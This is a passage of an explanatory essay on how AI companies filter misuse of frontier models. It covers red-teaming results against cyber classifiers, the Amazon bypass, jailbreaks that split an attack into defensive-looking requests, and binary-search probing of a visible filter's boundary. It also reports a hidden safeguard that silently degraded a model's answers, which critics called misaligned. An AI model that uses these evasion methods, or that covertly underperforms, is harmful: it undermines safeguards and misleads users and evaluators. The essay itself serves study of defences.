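In biology, the disagreement is more about whether the danger exists. An anonymous biologist made the skeptical case in a guest post, Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, soon after Fable 5 launched. The biologist argues that all technology is dual use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new technology has to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. Anthropic hasn't published such evidence for its models, whereas the block on harmless biology was obvious.

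The biologist also doubts that intelligence alone can achieve much in biology. Living systems are so complex that researchers have to study them through slow experiments, and even a superhuman model couldn't design a perfect drug by reasoning alone. The same limits would hold back someone trying to make a weapon. If capabilities grow gradually, as the biologist expects, society can respond to dangers as they appear and doesn't need to restrict the models in advance.

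Outsiders also have trouble checking Anthropic's evidence of risk, because it doesn't publish the contents of its biosecurity tests. The biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a public Anthropic test of biological data analysis, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One question is about which human organ a dataset came from, but the dataset contains mouse genes. The biologist admits that some of these criticisms may be mistaken, and errors in one test don't show that the unpublished ones are bad too. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies, and the post relies on Mechanize's essays for part of the argument about gradual progress.

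The biologist says that frontier models could save millions of lives, but concedes that a model able to invent a revolutionary technique might also be able to design deadly toxins. If models can greatly speed up medical research despite slow experiments, they may also speed up weapons research. Most attackers may lack the laboratories that pharmaceutical companies have, but the state weapons programs that Anthropic cites do have them.

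Anthropic's claims about uplift are narrower than the biologist's word "fear-mongering" suggests. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 could help make known weapons but could not replace the experts needed to make new ones, as it had judged for Fable 5. Opus 5.5 is about as capable as Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the more dangerous category.

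These categories don't explain how broad the filters are, however. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5, released in July, in the same category as Opus 5.5. Yet it gave Opus 5 the narrower biology safeguards used for Opus 4.8, and gave Opus 5.5 the expanded ones from Fable 5. This may be because Opus 5 was weak at long, unsupervised research projects, which Anthropic considers the most dangerous use in biology. But the biologist is right that outsiders can't check how Anthropic gets from its test results to a particular filter.

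Records of actual misuse don't settle whether the filters work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them in biology. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. The filters may have kept attackers away from Fable 5, or attackers may have found the older models good enough. Fable 5 had also been available for less than three months.

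The demand for evidence is reasonable for scams, which are common enough to be counted. It is harder to meet for engineered pandemics, because the first recorded failure may be a very serious one. Anthropic therefore has to argue from tests and expert judgment, which makes it more important that outsiders can inspect both.

### Checking who is asking

Trusted access gives a company information that isn't in the request. In the elephant example, the vet and the careful thief sent the same message, so no classifier could tell them apart, but the vet could show a license.

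An imperfect check on users can still help a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same penetration test, and one is a criminal and the rest are professionals. If the check rejects 95 percent of criminals and approves 90 percent of professionals, the share of criminals among approved users falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18,000. A classifier that reads only the request would leave the share unchanged.

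Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5, is the most powerful model offered through restricted access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced it for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, which the company runs with the US government, and promised a broader program later. A lower tier, the Cyber Verification Program, gives its members a version of Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions. That program began with Claude Opus 4.7, according to the security blogger jcmunera. The Life Sciences Verification Program and OpenAI's trusted access offer similar arrangements to biologists.

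Few people can use the most powerful versions. About 150 organizations in 15 countries had access to Mythos in June, according to Gadget Review's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’*. Moussouris expects that most organizations will never qualify, including those that most need help. A hospital with one overworked IT employee may have no security team to vouch for, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not belong to an organization at all.

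Vetting people also can't rule out later misuse. A vetted researcher can turn malicious, and a criminal can steal a researcher's account. A company that lifts its filters for approved users loses a layer of protection against both, so it needs to watch these accounts more closely than others.

Anthropic in effect gave trusted access to about 50,000 people without establishing that it could trust them. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological and chemical weapons classifiers didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Most of the people with access could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening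 that could stop even an attacker trying to make a known weapon. A later review of the 133 million exchanges found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Leaving dangerous skills out of training

A jailbreak can't extract a skill that a model doesn't have. A developer who can keep a dangerous skill out of the model doesn't have to recognize attackers or block harmless questions.

Anthropic has tried this for cyberattacks. With Opus 4.7 it experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills during training, and it avoided training the next two Opus models on cyber tasks at all. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the second of these, Opus 5, became much better at cyber tasks anyway, because it was more capable in general. On OSS-Fuzz, which tests whether a model can find and then exploit flaws with little human guidance, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5 but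 was far behind at turning them into working exploits.

This is close to ideal for defenders, who mainly need to find flaws. Anthropic therefore loosened the cybersecurity filter. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. The filter still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

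It isn't clear how much of the gap in exploitation came from the training choice. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with a version of Opus 5 trained on cyber tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks the choice explains only part of the gap.

The gap also closed two months later, when Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test Anthropic reported for it, and Anthropic temporarily widened the model's safety margin. Whatever Anthropic left out of Opus 5.5's training, Opus 5 had shown that general improvement brings back some of the skill, because writing exploits uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

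Biology may have the same problem, since Mythos 5's skill at predicting changes to a virus's shell also arose without specific training.

A filter can make exceptions for verified professionals, but a skill that a model lacks is unavailable to every user. A penetration tester who needs a skill that Opus 5 lacks has to get access to another model.

### Searching for misuse afterward

A filter has to act while a user is waiting. A later review can take longer, compare many conversations, and tolerate more false alarms, because a false alarm then doesn't block the user's answer. The review can also lead the company to close accounts and alert the authorities.

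The main difficulty is the amount of traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether it refused. Claude also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

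A separate model would have to process the whole conversation again. Claude has already processed it, and the results are still in memory, so an assessment from Claude requires only the short instruction and a few words of output. Claude's assessments should also improve as the models do, whereas a small classifier's judgments won't improve on their own.

Zhang and colleagues compared these self-assessments on Fable 5 with those of a stronger classifier, a language model given detailed instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that the stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94 percent of those it considered high priority. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so a well-disguised conversation that both missed wouldn't count as a miss.

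A false-positive rate of 1 percent produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier is always right. Self-assessment would find 78 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 130 would be correct. If it were used as a blocking filter, it would refuse roughly 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's precise weapons filter would have refused in its shadow deployment. It is much more useful for choosing what to examine more closely, especially since reviewers can use the priority scores to decide where to start. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

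One objection to letting a model check its own work is that a user who has talked it into helping may also have influenced its later assessment (O'Shei, 2026, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*). A separate classifier is less capable but hasn't been part of the conversation in the same way. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and separate classifiers.

Older research suggests the problem may be less severe than it sounds. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) tested general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as classifiers and found that they recognized harmful requests better than the specialized commercial filters it examined. Yet the general models often answered requests they had recognized as harmful. A model that fails to refuse a request can therefore still classify it correctly when asked. But the study used only single prompts,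 so it doesn't show what happens after a long conversation in which a user has worked to change the model's view.

Reviews also need access to the conversations, and some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep theirs. In November 2026 the company began a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way to find misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's cloud.

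Even a perfect review comes after the model has answered. That is often soon enough when a cyberattack or weapons project needs several weeks of help, because the company can cut off the attacker before it is finished, but it is too late when a few answers give an expert the one thing they were missing. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer and still runs classifiers that can block an answer before it reaches the user.

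## Does broader blocking stop determined attackers?

Determined attackers already use AI models. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organizations. The main factual dispute is whether a broad filter would delay such attackers much longer than a precise one would.

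### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would vary only the filter's breadth. A company could train three versions of the same classifier to protect the same model, using the categories that Anthropic published for cybersecurity. The narrow version would block only prohibited uses, such as ransomware. The middle version would also block high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, and the wide version would also block some low-risk requests as a safety margin. Equally skilled teams would then attack each version for several weeks, adapting their methods after every block.

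All the teams would have to attempt the same prohibited tasks. If low-risk tasks also counted, the wide filter would look stronger because it blocks them on purpose. The company would also run all three versions on the same ordinary traffic to measure how many harmless requests it must block for each extra day of resistance.

If the wide version held out for weeks and the narrow one for hours, the case for broad blocking would be strong. If all three versions held out for weeks, the extra breadth would only annoy users. If experts beat all three within a few days, the skeptics would be right that a company has to rely on something else.

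No AI company appears to have published a test like this. The closest evidence comes from red teaming of successive Claude models, but their filters differ not only in breadth but also in how Anthropic trained them and which model they protect.

### Red teaming Fable 5

In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected the cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It gave most testers offensive tasks, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building ransomware. Models like Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so if testers couldn't get Fable 5 to complete one, the safeguards were the likely reason. Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself, and others attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

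| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Gray Swan, private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Gray Swan, public contest | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
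| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | At least ten days | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 percent of tasks completed |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, made the fastest progress. Its red teamers needed only a few hours to get answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks, and were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute cautioned that it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so its timings can't be used to compare Fable 5 with other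 models.

Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming contests, collected far more attempts but fewer successes. Its participants worked under limits that a real attacker could avoid. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The contest on Fable 5 itself was brief and open only to people whose identities the organizers had verified.

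Anthropic's precise weapons filter has a similar record. Bounty participants rarely broke it, though outside experts found universal jailbreaks for one version. The subjects and tasks differed too much for a close comparison, but nothing in these records suggests that the broad filter was much harder to break.

The best evidence for broad blocking comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, which completed 73 percent of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57 percent on Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but only 5 percent on Fable 5. The attacker could adapt after each block and faced the same tasks each time, so this is close to a clean test.

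But Anthropic changed more than the filter's breadth. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also trained the new classifiers on attacks from its own automated red teamers, which may have made the classifiers especially good at stopping that kind of attacker. Anthropic describes some of the tasks as simple and dual-use, so the narrower filters on the Opus models may have deliberately allowed them. Part of the drop from 57 to 5 percent could then come from blocking low-risk work, which should be excluded from a clean test.

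An attacker whom Fable 5 blocks can also turn to Opus 4.8, where the same automated attacker completed more than half of the tasks. The filter on Fable 5 therefore gives little protection against attacks that Opus 4.8 can already carry out, but it matters for abilities that only the stronger model has. When tested on writing exploits for known Firefox flaws, the unfiltered model succeeded in 88.4 percent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. Anthropic chose red-teaming tasks that were easy enough for older models, so the results show how hard the filter is to get past, but not how often an attacker would obtain the abilities that older models lack.

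Attackers may also get something useful before the filter acts. On ExploitBench, where models try to build exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. This is a good catch rate, though nobody had tried to disguise the tasks. In 27 turns, a capable model may be able to do some of the analysis, which an attacker could then take to another model.

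The outside firms found some weak points. Trajectory Labs got the protected version of Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability by spending five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. It spent about five more days on another technique and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs reported that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared, not just to risky keywords. A third firm, ALICE, couldn't complete any of the tasks, though it found that the filter blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently.

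### The Amazon bypass and the export controls

Fable 5 had been public for three days when a reported bypass led to its suspension. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

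Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration, even the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, and says the classifier succeeds in over 99 percent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and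 the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The 99 percent figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported. A determined attacker would change it, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations.

The rise in false positives was hard to avoid. If Moussouris is right that the prompts were ordinary requests for help with fixing code, a classifier that blocks them must also block many defenders. Anthropic's fix made the filter broader in practice, and a company that keeps responding to reported bypasses this way can end up blocking more and more of a subject.

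### Did the bypass reach only the safety margin?

Anthropic argued that the technique got past the classifier but reached only routine defensive work, which the classifier had been blocking as a precaution. On this account, the wide margin worked as intended, because the bypass found within days of the launch gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

The tests of weaker models are good evidence that Fable 5's answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is. If the researchers had used the same prompts on software with better-hidden flaws, Fable 5 might have found some that no other model could. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but doesn't say in its account of the episode whether it tried the technique on harder targets.

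The exploit demonstration also fits awkwardly into Anthropic's published categories, which list exploit development as high-risk work and not as part of the safety margin. By those categories, the filter was supposed to stop the demonstration even without a margin, so the bypass went a little further than the margin. Anthropic's claim relies instead on what an attacker would gain from the demonstration, which was trivial. That seems the better standard for measuring harm.

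Anthropic also had a strong incentive to call the bypass minor while the government was keeping the company's best models offline. Moussouris had no such incentive, so her agreement makes Anthropic's account of the reported examples more credible, but it doesn't show how far the technique could have gone.

Another jailbreak claim from the launch week led to a similar dispute. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the researcher's examples didn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting truly dangerous material. Again the company judged the bypass by its output, which is reasonable as long as the person who found it was trying to get the most dangerous answers possible. Someone who only wants to show that the bypass works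 may stop much earlier.

An expert quoted in SC World's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* described the filters as "speed bumps rather than barricades" that would slow attackers but were unlikely to stop those with the time and resources to keep trying. The expert made this prediction before the Amazon episode, and the institute's results partly support it, since its red teamers made progress within hours. Franco (2026) ran a large automated campaign covering ten categories of harm and likewise concluded that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 can still be broken under sustained pressure.

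### Grading a jailbreak

The episode showed that companies and governments had no common way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that adds up scores on four measures. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
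| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A company may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. The Amazon bypass would probably get that rating, based on Anthropic's account of it.

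A scale like this can show when a safety margin makes jailbreaks less serious. A wide margin may not reduce the number of jailbreaks people find, and because it blocks more, there are more blocks to get around. Counting jailbreaks alone would therefore make a broad filter look worse than it is.

But the scale is less suited to measuring protection against the most determined attackers. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. A state-run team might spend months developing a universal jailbreak and then keep it secret. Supporters of broad blocking fear exactly this kind of jailbreak, but it would score zero for discoverability and might not count as critical unless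 Anthropic raised its level. Anthropic would also have trouble finding evidence of it.

### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic changed its cybersecurity filter to block fewer harmless requests and tested it against an adaptive attacker. This is the closest thing so far to a clean test of whether broader blocking stops determined attackers. The new filter allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code. In a sample of real traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, it blocked far fewer sessions than the previous filter, though still more than Opus 5's filter.

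Anthropic then ran an updated version of its automated attacker eight times on each model. Each task had a goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending a signal to the attacker's server, and a program checked whether the attacker had achieved it. Anthropic had replaced two tasks with seven new ones and improved the checks for cheating. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

This result favors precise filters. If all of Fable 5's broad blocking had been needed to stop the attacker, removing so many blocks should have let more attacks through. Some of those blocks apparently stopped only defenders. The scoring also suited this question better than the scoring in the June contests did, because most of these goals, such as ransomware and large-scale data theft, are clearly harmful.

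However, Anthropic narrowed only part of the filter and widened the safety margin around the rest. Either the wider margin or better training may have made up for any protection lost elsewhere, and the test can't show which. The test also used the same kind of attacker that Anthropic relies on when developing its classifiers.

Outside testers found that attackers can divide an attack into requests that each look defensive or educational, a weakness that a precise filter can hardly avoid. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had only found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack this way. Six of those led to no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got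 a working exploit only with the help of a second, weaker model, which supplied the steps that turned the material into an attack.

A broader filter could have blocked some of those pieces, but they included fixes for vulnerabilities and tests of those fixes. Blocking them would bring back the false positives that Anthropic had just removed. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable exploits without help from Fable 5.1. If that is correct, allowing the pieces did not add to what attackers could do. To check, someone would have to give the weaker model the same tasks by itself and compare the results.

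Two other testers had little success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on many red-teaming methods, including some from its contests. The attacker asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information for only two, both dual-use. In 24 other scenarios, each involving a file with a known flaw, it got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws but not to write a working exploit.

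Fable 5.2, released in November, reduced blocking further. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing it blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

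A filter that is only as robust as before leaves more risk, because the model behind it has improved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in testing, compared with 78.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. An attacker who gets past the filter can now use a more capable model, so to keep the expected harm from rising, Anthropic would have to make successful attacks rarer or catch them sooner by other means.

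### From weapons to dual-use work

Anthropic's precise weapons filter succeeded partly because of its subject. A useful answer about producing a chemical weapon has to include details that cooks and chemistry students rarely need, whereas in dual-use work, attackers and legitimate users may need the same answer.

Cybersecurity falls in between. Anthropic could allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code while blocking them in compiled programs, because a classifier can usually tell which one the user has supplied. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The distinction is imperfect, but it doesn't depend on the user's honesty. Penetration testing has no comparable visible sign to separate defenders from attackers, and Anthropic still blocks it for the general public. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also suggest cybersecurity is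 harder to filter than biology.

This overlap matters more when attackers adapt than an ordinary test would suggest. A virology filter might recognize every harmful request except the 10 percent that read exactly like a vaccine researcher's. It would miss 10 percent of the harmful requests in a fixed test set. But a determined attacker would learn to send only requests that read like a researcher's, and the filter would miss nearly all of them. The overlap is much smaller for a weapons filter, so attackers have fewer ways to make a harmful request look legitimate.

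A low miss rate on fixed questions therefore can't show that a precise filter would stop determined attackers in dual-use biology. The red-teaming results for Fable 5 don't show that a broad filter would, because they all concern cybersecurity, where Anthropic never tried to block the whole subject. The launch filter for biology came much closer to doing so, but no miss rate has been published for it, so it can't show whether broad blocking stops these attackers.

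An unreliable jailbreak is much less useful to a beginner in biology than in cybersecurity, because mistakes take longer to discover. A hacker can run an exploit and know within seconds whether it works, while someone trying to grow a dangerous virus may need weeks in a laboratory to learn that one instruction was wrong. But a state weapons program has laboratories and experts, and it may need help with only one step. The UK institute's red teamers got answers to single cyberattack questions within hours, even though Fable 5 had a very wide safety margin. If biologists could do the same with a virology filter, a state program might get the help it needed before Anthropic noticed.

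## Does telling users they were blocked force filters to be broader?

Attackers learn something from each failed attempt to get past Fable 5's filters. After a block, the app shows which model answered instead, and the API returns a refusal with a category of reason. At launch, Anthropic hid one safeguard to deny attackers this information, but it dropped the secrecy within two days.

### How a visible block reveals the boundary

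Suppose an attacker has 1,000 wordings of one request, ranked from openly harmful to innocent-looking, and the filter blocks the first 700. The attacker tries number 500 and is blocked, then tries number 750 and gets an answer, so the boundary is between them. Each further try halves the range. After about ten tries, the attacker finds number 701, the most openly harmful wording that still gets through.

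The company has to assume attackers will find this wording, so an answer to it has to be harmless. If the first 900 wordings could still produce something dangerous, the company has to block all 900, along with the ordinary requests that resemble them.

Suppose instead that the company hides the block, so that the model answers every wording but does worse on the first 700. Hard tasks often go wrong anyway, so if weakened answers fail 60 percent of the time and normal ones fail 40 percent, the attacker learns very little from a single failure. The attacker needs about 65 answers per wording to tell the two apart with 95 percent reliability, so the ten steps take about 650 answers instead of 10, and the attacker has to judge the quality of each one. An attacker who doesn't suspect a filter also has no reason to disguise requests, and even a narrow filter can catch undisguised ones.

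Anthropic gave much the same reasoning after its reversal, in a statement that Willison reprinted: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company explained that making them robust takes time, whereas it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

Some evidence suggests that feedback helps attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, points out that the UK AI Security Institute has built an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that learns from whether each attempt was flagged. Attackers also did better in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, where an automatic grader checked every answer, than in the earlier bounty program, though feedback wasn't the only difference between them.

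### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed three areas that its classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In the post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request in one of these areas went to Opus 4.8. Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard, against using the model to develop rival frontier models. This safeguard covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing the chips they run on.

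This safeguard made Fable 5's answers worse without switching models or showing a notice. The card listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model received it, adjusting the model's internal signals as it worked, and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

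Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added a national security reason. The company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips, for example.

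Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who had accepted the visible biology and cybersecurity filters, wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for the other subjects. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI systems, said nobody could tell a hidden intervention from an ordinary model failure.

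On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would do roughly what Lambert had suggested. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell users when it did so, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. In its June 11 rewrite of the system card, Anthropic said it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

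Many critics had objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, but the restriction stayed. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, raised an objection that a visible notice does not address. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while keeping others from doing the same, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

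It is unclear how many more false positives the visible version caused. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure to compare with the original 0.03 percent, and the government's export controls took Fable 5 offline on June 12, days after the change. One reader commented under *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* that Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader thought the work was good and would not have noticed the switch without being told.

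### The cost of an unannounced bad answer

A user who sees a block loses some time but knows to look elsewhere, whereas someone who gets a silently weakened answer may act on it. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described this risk as a developer who trains small models for his own travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of those models, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden rule had taken effect. He probably wasn't a target, but Anthropic had only given examples of frontier development without saying exactly what counted.

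Hidden interventions could do more harm in other subjects. The essay on the silent safeguards asks in a footnote why, if hidden interventions resist jailbreaks better, Anthropic didn't also use them against hackers. Fable 5 could pretend to search for vulnerabilities and report only trivial ones. An attacker would struggle to tell this from an honest search that found nothing serious, but so would a hospital's IT worker, who might then leave a serious flaw unpatched. With a visible block, the worker would at least know that Fable 5 hadn't checked the software.

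Mistakes in biology can take weeks to discover, so a subtly poor answer would set back a vaccine researcher as much as someone trying to make a weapon.

A hidden safeguard also affects people whose requests it never touches, because they can't tell whether their answers were weakened. Suppose a visible filter wrongly flags 3,000 of every million requests, and each error costs $1, for a total of $3,000. A narrower hidden filter wrongly weakens only 300 answers, but each error costs $5 because the user relies on the answer, for a total of $1,500. If 50,000 of the million requests come from people working on machine learning, and suspicion leads them to do 50 cents' worth of extra checking on each, the hidden filter costs another $25,000. With these invented figures, the visible filter is cheaper whenever the extra checking costs more than three cents for each of those 50,000 requests.

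Some researchers did react this way. Lambert reported that friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Users could also have avoided this problem by trusting Anthropic's estimate that few requests were affected, but the company had made that harder by leaving the safeguard out of its launch post. In an update after the reversal, Lambert credited Anthropic with changing course quickly but wrote that this had not fully repaired the broken trust.

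Independent tests also depend on notices. Visible blocks already made Fable 5 hard to evaluate, but testers could at least separate its answers from those of Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event that evaluators had to search for, while the API returned an outright refusal. Vals AI, a company that tests models, could therefore publish one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. If the safeguard were hidden, testers would see only a lower score and might underestimate the model's ability to do AI research. That would be especially unfortunate because governments and other companies need to know how much a model can speed up AI development.

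*Notes on Inference Integrity*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns more broadly that a company could use the methods behind the hidden safeguard to make a model less honest or less impartial for selected users, and that outsiders would have great difficulty finding out. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the model's values, says that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic had trained the model to follow this rule, but the hidden safeguard plausibly made the deployed system break it. Forethought wants companies to promise not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, to disclose any others prominently, and to apply their published rules to the whole system as well as the model.

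### Can a visible filter be narrow?

Anthropic's later filters suggest that a visible filter doesn't have to stay broad. Within months of the launch, the company greatly reduced wrongful blocks in biology and cybersecurity while still telling users about each block. Anthropic's explanation was as much about time as about breadth. A company that wants to launch before it has a robust classifier may have to choose between a broad visible filter and a narrow hidden one, but a few more months of work may let it narrow the visible one.

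Visible blocks can speed up that work, because users complain about them. The essay on the silent safeguards credits such complaints with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. Users can't report false positives they don't know about, so a hidden filter might stay inaccurate for longer, or gradually cover more subjects without outsiders noticing.

Secrecy also may not last against the attackers who matter most. One commenter under the essay predicted that Chinese developers would study the weakened answers for a few hours, learn to recognize them and treat them like open refusals. Another doubted this, since someone who has never seen Fable 5's best work on a problem has nothing to compare a weakened answer with. The second commenter has a point about the hardest tasks, but on easier ones an attacker could give the same problem to Opus 4.8 and become suspicious if Fable 5 did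 no better.

To measure how much broader a safeguard needs to be when users can see it, a company would have to build hidden and visible versions, tune both until skilled attackers succeeded equally often, and compare their false positives on the same traffic. Anthropic's claim that the hidden version could be narrower is plausible, but the company hasn't published such a comparison, so nobody outside it can say how much narrower.

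### Between hidden and visible blocking

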